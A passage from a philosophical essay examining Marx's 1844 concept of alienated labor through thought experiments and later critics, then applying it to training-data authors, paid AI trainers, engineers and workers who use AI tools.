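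In the third manuscript, Marx adds that capital also rules the capitalist's private life. He contrasts the rich spendthrift, who still sees wealth as his own power, with the sober industrialist, who spends on pleasure only as much as his business can replace with profit. Marcuse calls the industrialist's kind of ownership "a state of being possessed".

On this reading, the inhuman power is a case of impersonal domination, which means subjection to a social process, such as competition, that no particular person directs. Marx calls the power inhuman because nobody controls it and it operates regardless of what people need, though it consists only of what people do. His notes on Mill support this reading. He writes there that where money mediates between people, each person regards his own activity and his relation to others as a power independent "of him and them".

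This reading fits most of the texts, but it requires Marx to give up his claim in "Estranged Labour" that if the product is a hostile and powerful object for the worker, then someone else who is hostile and powerful must be its master. If competition can be the alien power, there may be no such person. Marx can still conclude that the alien power consists of relations between people, but this leaves open whether anyone in particular holds it.

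It also doesn't follow that the owner and the weaver are equally its victims. The first manuscript breaks off after three points about the non-worker. In one, Marx says that what is an *activity* of alienation in the worker is a *state* of alienation in the non-worker. In another, he says that the non-worker does to the worker everything that the worker does against himself, but doesn't do to himself what he does to the worker. For example, when the price of calico falls, the mill owner has to save money somewhere, but competition doesn't make him cut the weaver's wage before he sells his carriage.

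### A cooperative that cuts its own pay

Suppose twenty weavers own their mill together. Each weaver's weekly cloth sells for 30 shillings. Yarn and repairs cost 10 shillings, which leaves 20 shillings in pay. A larger mill with newer looms then brings the market price of the cloth down by a sixth, to 25 shillings. Costs stay the same, so the members vote to cut their pay by a quarter, to 15 shillings.

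The cooperative's members own the looms, and they own the cloth until they sell it, so their product has no master behind it. Marx could call the owner of the larger mill the alien power, though that owner may never have heard of the cooperative and has no claim on anything its members make. Suppose the larger mill is also a cooperative, whose members lowered their price only because they feared that others would do so first. Both groups are now poorer, which nobody wanted, and no owner has gained. Customers have gained cheaper cloth, but they don't command anyone.

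The cloth fails the second of the five conditions for an alien power because it belongs to its makers. Its price meets the conditions better. The weavers and their rivals produce the price together by what they offer and accept, none of them owns it, and a fall in it can reduce their pay against their will. This case supports the passage about an inhuman power and counts against the claim that the product must have another person as its master.

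The cooperative still has advantages over the private mill. Its members can share the loss equally, work shorter hours, or sell a few looms, and none of them can dismiss the others to protect a private profit. The two cooperatives could even agree to stop undercutting each other, though a third mill might then undercut them both.

### A factory that belongs to everyone

Marx thought that a society without private employers could still be alienated. If everyone received equal wages, as the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon demanded, society itself would become what Marx calls "an abstract capitalist". He returns to the idea in the third manuscript, where he attacks a crude form of communism that makes everyone a worker and pays equal wages out of communal capital, with "the community as universal capitalist".

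The remark also applies to nationalized industry, though Marx wasn't writing about it. Suppose the weaver works in a state mill in a country of ten million citizens. The cloth belongs to the state, and so in a sense to her, but she still can't take it home, decide what to weave, or use the loom without permission.

Who has power over her depends on how the country is governed. If a few officials set her quota and live well on what she produces, Marx's argument works as he intended, because she has human masters even though they are not the legal owners. If she and her fellow citizens elect the officials, the order to weave faster may come from a majority to which she belongs. The owner is then a community that includes her, not "some other man than the worker". Marx writes of society as an abstract capitalist shortly after arguing that only another human being can own the alien product, and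 he doesn't seem to have noticed the difficulty.

### An organism that escapes

In the third case, a company's researchers engineer a bacterium that digests plastic waste. It escapes and spreads through the town where they live, eating through water pipes and the insulation on electric cables. The researchers made it, but it no longer belongs to them or, in practice, to anyone. (The company may hold a patent, but this only lets it stop others from making or selling the bacterium.) The bacterium doesn't depend on the researchers' will, it has considerable power over their lives, and the more it grows, the worse off they are. It seems to meet all five conditions for an alien power more clearly than the weaver's cloth does.

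Marx could reply that the bacterium has gone back to the elementary powers of nature and is no longer a product. But he ruled out nature only as a master of labor, and the researchers never worked *for* the bacterium. His question about whom the product belongs to doesn't arise here, so his argument gives no reason to think a human being must be behind the harm.

Or he could look for directors who saved money on safety. They may well exist, and the town would be right to blame them. But they can't recall the bacterium the way a mill owner can reopen a mill. Taking over the company would give the town the laboratory but wouldn't remove the bacterium from its pipes.

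Marx's best reply is that the bacterium is dangerous but doesn't dominate anyone, because it gives no orders and wants nothing from people. That is a reasonable use of "dominate", but competition gives no orders and wants nothing either. If he counts competition as a power over the capitalist, he needs another reason to exclude the bacterium.

The reason could be that competition would stop if people dealt with one another differently, whereas the bacterium would go on growing if everyone left the town. This difference affects what people can do about each. But it also means that something people have made can have power over them without being another person or a relation between people. That possibility also matters for AI systems, but Marx doesn't consider it in 1844, when cloth, machines and money had power over people only as long as other people used them in certain ways.

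### Private property as effect and cause

Marx concludes that another person owns the product, and then argues that the worker creates this owner's position. Through her alienated labor, the weaver produces cloth and also, in Marx's words, "the domination of the person who does not produce". He therefore thinks that private property was at first an effect of alienated labor and only later also a cause.

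Once the two exist, they sustain each other, since the sale of the weaver's cloth pays for the looms she will need next week. In *Antithesis of Capital and Labour. Landed Property and Capital*, a surviving fragment of the second manuscript, Marx writes, "The worker produces capital, capital produces him".

Marx's claim that alienated labor came before private property is much harder to accept. Before anyone could work for wages, somebody else must already have owned a loom or a field. His comparison with the gods doesn't help, because on Feuerbach's theory there were no gods until people imagined them, whereas a landlord can fence off a common before anyone works for him.

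Marcuse tries to avoid the problem by denying that either came first. In his view, the alienation of labor already is the relation between master and servant. But Marx says that one causes the other, which is impossible if they are the same thing. Marcuse admits that the manuscripts don't explain how alienation began. He finds in them only the idea that making objects has a built-in tendency toward alienation, because people first encounter objects as something foreign, and he thinks this can't be explained further. That idea is uncomfortably close to Hegel's view, which Marx rejected, that people can't make things without losing themselves in them.

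Marcuse explains why the order mattered to Marx. He says Marx was convinced that people who know their own history can't fall into a situation they haven't created, and that only they can free themselves from it. If workers create the owner's power, they can also end it. But the captives of a slave raid didn't create their situation, and they can still revolt, because their masters depend on their work every day. So the hope that workers can free themselves requires only that their labor keeps private property going, which is the more plausible half of what Marx says.

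### The charge of circularity

An obvious objection to Marx's procedure is that he takes the concept of alienated labor from an economy that already has private property and then derives private property from that concept, even though he had just criticized the economists for assuming what they ought to explain.

Marx saw part of the problem, since he concedes that he obtained the concept of alienated labor from "the movement of private property". That isn't a problem in itself, because people often discover a cause through its effects. The objection becomes serious if alienated labor can't exist without private property, because Marx would then be explaining private property by something that requires it. Bárzana's example of the carpenter suggests that alienated labor does require private property, since the carpenter loses the table only if someone else already owns the oak and the tools.

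Bárzana accepts that the theory is circular. Estrangement from the product presupposes estrangement from the activity of work, which presupposes that human beings have a species-being and are estranged from it. This presupposes a division between classes, in which one group has separated another from nature and takes what the other produces. That is estrangement from the product again. Bárzana denies that the circle is vicious, because the process the theory describes is itself circular. The four dimensions of estrangement sustain one another like the organs of a living body. Each round also draws in more workers and more of nature, so Bárzana prefers to call the process a spiral.

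This is a good explanation of why alienation continues. A weaver may borrow because she is poor and be poor because of the interest, and this isn't circular, because one month's interest leads to the next month's loan. But there must have been a first loan, and alienation also needs a beginning. Bárzana supplies one, in which one group expropriates another and forces it to sell its labor, as Marx would later describe in *Capital*. That history is plausible, but it reverses the order Marx gives in 1844, because peasants whom a landlord drives off their fields lose their land before they alienate their labor to him.

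Bárzana also uses the circle to argue that no single dimension is the root of the others, so ending class division alone would not end alienation. But if each dimension presupposes the next all the way round, none can exist without the rest, and ending any one would end all four. The conclusion follows only if the dimensions also cause one another, as Bárzana thinks they do, distinguishing causes from presuppositions in a note. People could then remove one dimension and find that the others bring it back. The twenty weavers, for example, have no employer, but if the price of cloth keeps falling, they may have to sell their looms to the larger mill and ask it for work.

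## What it would mean to recover the product

The twenty weavers own their looms and can still lose them when prices fall, so ending alienation must take more than giving workers the property they work with. In 1844 Marx wrote much less about the remedy than about alienation itself. His remedy was reappropriation, which means bringing a separated product or power back under the control of those who made it. He describes it most clearly in his notes on James Mill.

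### Producing "as human beings"

Mill held that a man produces only because he wishes to have something, and that if he makes more than he wants for himself, he means to exchange the surplus. Marx accepts this as a description of production under private property. He then supposes that two people had produced "as human beings" instead, and lists four things the producer would gain. Say a weaver makes a blanket because her neighbor's child is cold:

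1. She puts her own character into the blanket. She enjoys this while she weaves, and afterward she can look at the blanket and see what she is capable of.
2. When the child sleeps under it, she has the satisfaction of knowing that her work has met a human need.
3. She links the neighbor to the rest of humankind. He feels that she completes something in him, and she knows that she has a place in his thoughts and his love.
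4. By expressing her own life she has helped him to express his, and in doing so she has realized what Marx calls her "communal nature".

The neighbor gains a blanket that somebody made because he needed it, and learns that another person's abilities make up for what he lacks. Marx adds that the relationship runs both ways, so if the neighbor builds her a shelf, he gains everything she gained by making the blanket. Their products would be "so many mirrors" in which they saw their own nature.

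Under private property, Marx writes in the third manuscript, everyone "speculates on creating a new need in another" to make him spend. In the notes on Mill he says that people who live by exchange understand only the language of their goods. A neighbor who asked a weaver for a blanket and had nothing to offer in return would feel humiliated, and the weaver would think him impudent or mad.

The blanket now belongs to the neighbor, so it still meets the second condition for an alien power, but it doesn't harm the weaver. Recovering the product therefore can't simply mean keeping it. It depends on whether she decided to make the blanket, knew what it was for, and can recognize her own purpose in what becomes of it.

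The example is favorable because neighbors know each other. A railway bolt has to fit a standard, so it shows nobody's character, and its maker will never meet most of the passengers who depend on it. Marx doesn't say who would make the bolts, or how anyone would decide how many to make.

### The remedies Marx rejects

Higher wages would not let workers recover the product, because the employer would still decide what the work is for. Equal wages would only put everyone in the worker's position. Marx thinks wages and private property can only be abolished together.

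Marx also considers credit. The followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon thought banking would gradually end the estrangement between people, because loans rest on trust rather than metal. Marx thinks it makes the estrangement worse. When a lender calls a man "good", he means what Shylock meant, that the man can pay. A poor borrower's talents, virtues and life itself become the lender's security, and his death is the worst outcome for the lender because the capital is lost. Someone the bank turns away stays poor and also gains a reputation for being untrustworthy. This account is shrewd but one-sided. A loan that bought the weaver a loom would free her from the mill owner, though she would then be in debt to the lender.

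Marx attacks what he calls crude communism, which would make the community a universal capitalist, at greater length than any other remedy. In *Private Property and Communism*, he says its supporters still think that the purpose of life is to possess things. They want to destroy anything that only some people can possess, and would disregard even talent. He attributes this to envy, and thinks the proposal to hold women in common exposes the whole idea, since it still treats women as property. He says such people have not gone beyond private property, or even reached it. If the twenty weavers burned their one good loom because they couldn't all have one like it, they would be more equal, but none of them would have recovered anything.

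Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, finds it unclear what Marx gains by turning questions about private property into questions about alienation. He allows that Marx tries to draw one concrete point from this, the criticism of crude communism. That point is important because anyone who thinks private owners are the whole problem will expect the problem to disappear with them, and Marx had a reason in 1844 to expect otherwise.

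### Positive abolition

Marx calls his own alternative the *positive* abolition of private property. The German word, *Aufhebung*, can mean canceling something or preserving it, and he wants to do both. People would end the private ownership of industry but keep "the entire wealth of previous development", including its science, machinery and art. He claims, without sufficient argument, that this would resolve the conflicts between human beings and nature, between freedom and necessity, and between the individual and the species.

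His remarks about appropriation are more useful. Marx thinks people make things their own by seeing, hearing, thinking and acting, and that they have to develop the senses to do it. Private property, he says, has made people so stupid that they think an object is theirs only when they have it. A dealer in minerals sees a stone's market value but not its beauty. The finest music means nothing to an unmusical ear, and a starving man hardly cares what form his food takes. In this sense, a schoolteacher who borrows and reads a mill owner's books may appropriate them more fully than the owner, who has never opened them.

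Recovering the product requires some control over it as well as appreciating it. A reader can appreciate borrowed books, but their owner can still ask for them back. Similarly, a weaver might come to admire the power loom as a piece of engineering and still be locked out of the mill.

Marx doesn't see even this communism as the goal of human development. He compares it with atheism, which affirms humanity by denying God and loses its point once nobody feels the need to deny him. People who had long lived without private property would have no reason to define their society by its absence.

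### Why the objects have to stay

Marx's criticism of Hegel excludes two further ways of overcoming alienation, which are getting rid of the product and merely understanding it. (The criticism was no finished essay. The editors at Progress Publishers put it together from scattered pages and placed it last, as Marx had indicated.)

In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy in General*, Marx argues that Hegel reduces the human being to self-consciousness. On this view, wealth and the state offend such a being simply because they are objects, and it overcomes its alienation by recognizing that the object was its own thought all along. Marx concludes that, for Hegel, ending estrangement also means ending objectivity.

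People who had recovered their products would still depend on looms, fields and one another. Marx's reason is that people have bodies. A hungry person needs food that exists outside them, just as a plant needs the sun. A being with nothing outside it could not need anything or act on anything, and Marx writes that "A non-objective being is a non-being." He says communism is "no loss of the objective world created by man."

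Marx also objects that recognition leaves everything unchanged. On Hegel's account, a person who has understood that law or religion is an alienated human creation can feel at home in it as it is.

Marx's second complaint, that Hegel overcomes alienation only in thought, is stronger than his first, that Hegel does so by abolishing the object. Marx himself reports Hegel's formula that consciousness is "at home in its other-being", and nobody can be at home in something that no longer exists. Hegel may have meant only that objects stop being foreign. He would still have to explain why a change of mind is enough when the mill owner controls the product.

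### The objection from scale

Nobody who works on a national railway controls it. The driver follows a timetable, and the people who write the timetable have to fit it to track that earlier generations laid. A minister who wants to change either may wait years. This would be true whether the railway belonged to shareholders, the state or the staff.

Marcuse eventually concluded that common ownership would not end alienation. In a 1955 passage quoted in *Alienation Redux*, he says most people work for an apparatus that "operates as an independent power", and that the work becomes more alien as it becomes more specialized. The American sociologist Robert Blauner blamed alienation on the large organizations and impersonal bureaucracies of every industrial society. The philosopher Lucien Goldmann was more hopeful. He predicted in 1959 that planning would eliminate the rule of things over people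 in the Soviet Union and weaken it in the West, but, as Musto says, history proved him wrong.

Planning could deal with part of the problem. If all the mills agreed on prices and output, they would no longer drive one another to cut pay. But the agreement would bind each weaver, and her share in making it might be tiny. If every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, one member's vote decides the result about 18 percent of the time in a cooperative of twenty, but only about once in 4,000 votes among ten million people. If each of the other ten million is even slightly more likely to vote yes, say by 51 percent to 49, her vote practically never decides the result. She would therefore have about as little control over a national plan as she once had over the price of calico.

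Marx partly answers this objection when he warns against treating "society" as an abstraction opposed to the individual, because "The individual is the social being." Even a scientist who works alone uses a language and materials that other people have given him. Marx would therefore count a plan that weavers experienced as an outside force as a failure. But he doesn't explain here how to avoid that outcome when, for example, a weaver votes for a nine-hour day, loses, and has to work longer.

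A better reply is that casting the deciding vote is a poor measure of control. A private owner can ignore his weavers as long as they have nowhere else to go, but an elected board that ignores most of them will lose office. Many decisions can also be made locally. The people in the weaving shed can set the speed of the looms themselves, where each vote matters. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because millions of people would still have to coordinate how much yarn to spin.

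Some versions of the objection also mistake any constraint for alienation. Marcuse wrote in 1933 that everyone who works has to submit to the thing they work on, and that this alienation can never be eliminated. By that standard the weaver is alienated even when she makes the neighbor's blanket, because she has to adapt to how wool behaves.

Lukács had made a similar mistake in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), and in his 1967 preface he called it a "fundamental and crude error". In the book, the workers end alienation by becoming conscious of themselves as the makers of history, so that the maker and the thing made coincide. He later described this as an attempt "to out-Hegel Hegel". Ending alienation this way would require ending objectification, and people can't live together without it, since even speech turns thoughts into something outside the speaker. Alienation begins only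 when the forms people create subjugate or cripple them. He suspected the error had helped the book's success, because it made a fault of class society resemble what other philosophers were calling the human condition.

On Lukács's later view, a railway timetable is in itself a useful objectification. It becomes alienating if, for example, it makes drivers work while exhausted and they have no way to get it changed. On this view, scale makes it more likely that drivers can't get the timetable changed, but it is not itself the harm.

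Talk of recovery also assumes that people once had the control they now lack. Jaeggi rejects this assumption. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she writes of appropriation rather than reappropriation, because what confronts people at first really is foreign to them and there was no original harmony to restore. This fits the railway, since no driver now working ever controlled it. She has nothing to get back, but she may still be able to make the railway her own by taking part in running it. The account fits the cloth less well, because the weaver did make it.

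Weber (2014) describes how Jaeggi and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa have both tried to rebuild the concept of alienation without assuming a human essence. But *Reconstructing alienation*, an essay in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, echoes other critics' doubts that Jaeggi's version is still of much use for criticizing society. For example, a driver might make her job her own by growing fond of a bad timetable, even though the timetable hasn't improved.

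### Did Marx keep the idea?

Marx soon became wary of the word "estrangement". In the first chapter of *The German Ideology* (1845–46), reprinted in *Selected Works of Karl Marx*, he and Engels put it in quotation marks, as a term that philosophers will understand. They describe the "consolidation of what we ourselves produce into an objective power above us" and trace this power to a division of labor that people have not chosen. They also argue that estrangement can end only where production is already highly developed, because otherwise communism would merely make poverty general, which is a more practical objection to crude communism than the charge of envy.

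The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 is harsher, mocking German socialists who claim to represent "Human Nature" and "Man in general", a man who belongs to no class and exists only in philosophical fantasy. Kamenka quotes this passage and remarks that Marx himself still believed in such a being in 1844. The *Manifesto* also mocks writers who took French criticism of money and wrote "Alienation of Humanity" underneath it, which is close to what Marx had done in his notes on Mill.

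Althusser concluded that there was a break between the early Marx and *Capital*. In his view, *Capital* explains capitalism by the structure of production and no longer relies on the lost human essence he found in the early writings. He thought the 1844 manuscripts were further from Marxism than anything else Marx wrote. He also said, rightly, that any discussion of the early writings was political. The political scientist Iring Fetscher thought that Soviet readers would have recognized their own situation in Marx's attacks on domination, and that this was why the early writings never appeared in large, cheap Russian editions.

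The texts show a good deal of continuity. In the notes on Mill, Marx wrote about the domination of the thing over the person and added "of the product over the producer". Twenty years later, in a draft for *Capital* from 1863–64 quoted in *Alienation Redux*, he calls the capitalist's rule over the worker the rule of things over man and, again, "of the product over the producer". *Capital* also repeats the comparison with religion. In religion, people are governed by the products of their own brains, and under capitalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, each is "governed by the products of his own hand."

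The sentence about the hand concludes an argument that wages can rise under capitalism, but never far enough to threaten the accumulation of capital. That role in the argument makes it more than a leftover from Marx's early work, which is how a follower of Althusser could dismiss these phrases. Later in the same chapter, Marx says that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot must grow worse whether the pay is high or low. He had kept the inverse relation but no longer based it on low wages, which was wise because British wages were rising by then.

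Althusser is right that Marx's explanation changed. In 1844 Marx tried to derive private property from alienated labor, while in *Capital* he explains profit by the unpaid part of the working day and describes how landlords and states drove people off the land. But if Althusser's break means that Marx also gave up the idea of a product that rules its makers, the evidence is against Althusser. Musto defends the continuity without treating the 1844 manuscripts as the key to all of Marx's work. He thinks that if Marx had stopped with them, Marx would now appear in philosophy textbooks beside Bruno Bauer.

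Marx's remedy changed more than his complaint did. In the notes on Mill, work done in a human way is itself "an enjoyment of life". Mészáros (1970), in *The controversy about Marx*, quotes a more sober passage from the third volume of *Capital*. There, the producers bring their dealings with nature under common control and spend as little effort on them as they can, but this work remains "a realm of necessity". Freedom begins beyond it, and people first need a shorter working day. For the weaver, this would mean a share in running the mill and a shorter shift, but Marx does not say in this passage that she would see herself in the cloth.

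## The people who make AI systems and what they lose

The weaver clearly made the cloth, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has several kinds of maker. Engineers write a program and run it on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns to predict how a passage continues. Most of the people who wrote that text did so for some other purpose. Contractors then write sample answers and grade the system's attempts, and the engineers use this material to improve the system. People who use the finished system in their jobs aren't its makers in the same way, but they give it part of the work they used to do.

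Marx thought that three things happened to the weaver together: he lost the product, he lost the activity, and he became poorer the more he produced. Any one of these can happen to the people who make AI systems without the other two.

### Human abilities in a machine

*Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* (Nieto, 2025) applies the 1844 manuscripts to language models. Nieto starts from the sociologist Elena Esposito's view that these systems take part in communication without understanding it. They recombine patterns from what people have written, and the reader supplies the meaning. Nieto infers that when a model summarizes a report or keeps to the style of a business letter, it displays human abilities that now exist in a lasting form outside the people who had them. This is objectification in Marx's sense, and Nieto agrees with Marx that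 it does no harm in itself.

The harm comes from the social relations in which people make and use the models. Companies own them, build them from the language of people who mostly receive nothing for it, and design them to earn money. Under these conditions, Nieto argues, human abilities return in forms that dominate the people they came from. Nieto lists unpaid contributors, content moderators, annotators (who label data), engineers and the workers who make the hardware among those whose alienated labor goes into a model. Since ownership is to blame, not the technology, the remedy is to keep the models and put them under the joint control of developers, users, maintainers and cultural workers.

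The first half of this argument is convincing, at least for what a model learns from text, but the second half is less so. Nieto's main examples of domination concern users, who phrase requests to suit the system, accept its standard formulations, and write what does well in a platform's statistics. These influences are real, but so is that of a publisher's style guide, and they affect people as users, whether or not they contributed any text to the model.

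Nieto's list also groups people who sold their working time with people who sold nothing. Annotators and engineers work for pay under someone else's direction, as the weaver did. Most people who wrote the training text never worked for an AI company.

### Authors who were never hired

Suppose a retired chemist spends her evenings answering students' questions on a public internet forum. Nobody pays her or tells her which questions to answer, and she enjoys the work. It has none of Marx's four marks of alienated work, and resembles the work of a weaver who makes a blanket because a neighbor's child is cold. Years later, a company copies her answers into the training text of a language model.

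Marx infers that if the product is alien to the worker, the work itself must be too. That inference fails for the chemist, as it did for the tenant farmer, because nobody had paid her for the evenings she spent writing her answers, and the company took the text long afterward. She also still has the answers, which remain on the forum where she posted them, whereas the weaver no longer has the cloth once the mill owner takes it.

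It is also a stretch to call the model her product. If she wrote 100,000 words and the training text contains ten trillion, she contributed one word in every hundred million. Nieto could reply that authors made the model together, just as workers as a class made the looms that each of them depends on. This is reasonable, but it makes the loss collective too, and authors have little in common as a class. Some died centuries ago, and others would be glad that their answers still help students.

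Living authors have most clearly lost a say in how others use their work. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, lists consent, ownership and missing compensation as the main concerns about training data, and adds that imitation sharpens these concerns because people can see whose work a system resembles. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. Nine disliked generative AI, six of them strongly, and two liked it. The researchers recruited volunteers through Reddit and Twitter, so these numbers are weak evidence about artists in general. The objectors' art depends on relationships with other people, and they thought that both the making and the use of generative AI disregarded such relationships.

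Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research on fan-fiction writers who fought back by taking their stories off the public internet or deliberately writing explicit ones to spoil the data. These tactics resemble a strike and sabotage, but they are much weaker than a weavers' strike. A mill stops if its weavers leave together, whereas an existing model keeps working after a writer removes her stories, and she loses her readers. Unlike the weaver, though, she can keep working without anyone's permission.

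The chemist is more like the laborers who fished in a marsh until its owner drained it. People built the forum together, and it has become a source of private income. Unlike the marsh, the forum still exists, at least at first. But if students start asking the model instead, she will have no questions left to answer and will lose an activity she loved, even though she never had an employer.

Translators have more to lose. According to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), they use AI, teach it, are replaced by it and supply the high-quality data it still needs. A translator sells clients one finished text at a time, and the contract treats each as a separate item. But a model trained on thousands of these texts learns the patterns of judgment in them. A company thus acquires something very close to the translator's judgment, which the translator never offered for sale.

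Marx's inverse relation, in which workers become poorer the more they produce, has a mechanism here that his example lacks. The weaver's cloth harms her only through what the owner buys with the proceeds, but a model that has learned from translations can translate, so the better the translators' work, the better the competitor they face. The relation is false for the model's sources as a whole, since a chemist whose papers it learned from is no poorer and may find it useful. It is plausible for people who sell the kind of text the model produces.

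### Paid to teach a machine one's own job

An AI model can improve at programming by trial and error because a computer can automatically check whether a program runs. No comparable automatic check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their own fields.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, tells the story of a woman under the pseudonym Katya. She was a freelance journalist before moving into content marketing, where AI took over much of the work. While unemployed, she received an invitation from Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her sensible questions about her résumé. She signed a contract, agreed to install monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred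 people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and lists of exactly what made those answers ideal.

Managers told her only that the system belonged to "the client". She still found the work interesting and well paid, and felt she had a real job again. The project stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving to rent an apartment. At $45 an hour, the lowest rate in the advertisement that first led her to Mercor, two eight-hour days would have earned her $720. The company's next offer gave her 45 minutes' notice of an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

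Katya's product belonged to the client and her hours belonged to whoever was monitoring them, so she meets Bárzana's definition of alienated labor as clearly as the weaver does. In some ways she was worse off, because the weaver knew who owned the mill and could see what she was making, while Katya didn't know what her answers were for. But Katya felt at home in the work and liked it partly for its own sake.

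*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes two ideas from later Marxist writers that apply here. In the 1970s, Harry Braverman argued that employers gain control by separating the planning of work from its execution. The engineer Frederick Taylor had watched skilled workers, broken their tasks into measured steps, and given the planning to managers. Expert trainers do something similar to themselves when they write down what makes an answer good, since other people can then reproduce that judgment without them. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their quotas. Their enjoyment was real, and he thought management also secured their consent through it. This explains how Katya could enjoy the work and still have no power over it, though it shouldn't become a reason to discount whatever workers say they like.

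Expert trainers' circumstances vary a great deal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra money, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds a portfolio and plans a client's retirement. Unlike Katya, a full-time adviser who does this work at weekends can refuse a bad project.

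Futurism reports a study led by the labor researcher Tim Newman in which about 86 percent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. Those figures don't establish that the work made people poor, because people who are short of money are more likely to take it. They do suggest that workers can be paid a high hourly rate and still have a low income.

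Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) argues the other side, calling professional training work the one clear example of a new kind of job that AI has created. About 30,000 people, among them lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, work for Mercor by the hour. This work is valuable to someone whose old occupation is shrinking. But once the trainers finish a set of criteria, the client may not need that work again, so these jobs last only as long as there is something left to teach.

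In a made-up case, 20 of 1,000 financial advisers each spend 50 hours training a model at $120 an hour and earn $6,000. The model then takes enough business to reduce every adviser's income by $2,000 a year. After three years, the 20 trainers have broken even, and the other 980 advisers have each lost $6,000 without having worked on the model. No trainer could have prevented this by refusing alone, since the company would have hired somebody else. If all 1,000 had refused together, they might have delayed it, but they compete with one another much as the two weaving cooperatives did.

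The inverse relation is therefore more plausible for an occupation as a whole than for the individuals who train the models. Nobody has yet measured how much income financial advisers lose because some of them trained a model. The people with the strongest complaint often had no part in making the model, although Marx's argument implies that its makers would have the strongest complaint.

### Engineers whose product writes code

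An engineer at an AI company is a wage worker by Marx's definition, though a very well-paid one. The company buys her hours and owns the model she works on. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, filed the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. According to the opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its employees will receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters and no economic rights. These votes may matter more than they seem to, since Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees and founders together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the directors.

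Engineers at such companies commonly also own shares or options, which become more valuable as the model improves. Marx's weaver and mill owner are two people with opposed interests, but the engineer is a little of both. If the company replaced her with the model she helped build, she would lose her salary as a worker but might make money as an owner.

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude," 2026) reports on the filing. According to Infobae's report of the same month, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

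The engineers' work has clearly changed, but these figures don't show that they have stopped programming. If output per engineer is 45 times what it was in 2024 and people still write a tenth of it, each engineer writes four and a half times as much as before. If they write only a fiftieth, each writes slightly less than before. The amount of code also doesn't measure how good or necessary it is.

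The engineers' work has changed in the opposite direction from the one Braverman described. His factory workers still carried out the work but no longer planned it, whereas the engineers still do the planning, at least for now, and Claude does most of the execution. Whether an engineer feels this as a loss depends on what she valued in the work. Suppose the cello maker's firm gave her a machine that carved perfectly to her instructions, so that she could try more designs in a month than she used to in ten years. She would be happier if she loved designing, but if she loved carving by hand, she would lose the best part of her day even though she kept her job, title and salary.

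Of the four groups, engineers least fit Marx's claim that workers become poorer and weaker as their product grows more powerful. They have grown richer as their product has improved, and they are still hard to replace. But they could lose bargaining power. An engineer who can threaten to leave has some influence over what the company builds. She will have less if the model can both plan and do the work, so a cautious engineer would use her influence before then.

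### Working through the system

Far more people use AI at work than build it. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot didn't make the chatbot, so the question is how using it affects her relation to her own contracts.

Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, had online volunteers prepare for a negotiation. The volunteers represented a fictional charity that wanted to bring food to a refugee camp, and they had fifteen minutes to read fifteen documents about the militia member who controlled access to it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four arrangements:

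- the documents and a notepad
- the same with a chatbot
- a chatbot and a finished AI analysis of the case
- a chatbot and an empty outline that filled up as the volunteer talked to it

Everyone answered written questions about the case, then rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for it, and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

Together, the three groups with AI felt 0.42 standard deviations less ownership than the group with only a notepad. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would report more ownership than a randomly chosen person with it about 62% of the time. The two groups with a prepared or growing analysis felt less ownership than the group with the plain chatbot, by 0.23 standard deviations. The AI groups also did slightly better work, covering 3.65 percentage points more of what experienced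 negotiators thought a good answer should contain.

However, AI did not make people feel less in control. The average sense of control was between 5.04 and 5.12 on a seven-point scale in every group. The experiment also detected no difference in feelings of ownership between users who directed the analysis step by step and those who received it complete. Deciding what happens and feeling that the result is one's own are apparently separate, although Marx and most of his interpreters tend to treat them together.

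The experiment has limits. Ma and colleagues analyzed 800 of the 1,712 people who entered, and the share who finished ranged from 45 to 55 percent across the groups, which could have distorted the comparison. The participants were not professional negotiators and would never meet the militia member. All of them had sold their time to the researchers for $7, so the experiment, like the European survey of employees, measures only the feeling.

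The feeling may also have been accurate. If a chatbot does part of the reasoning, a person is right to say that the result reflects her own reasoning less. Someone who sends her tax return to an accountant doesn't regard the arithmetic as her own either, and nobody thinks she is alienated from it. She would be alienated only if the work ought to be hers. That is much more plausibly true of a lawyer's judgment about what her client needs than of the numbering of the clauses.

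Losing a skill is easier to recognize as a harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish clinics began using it to spot growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

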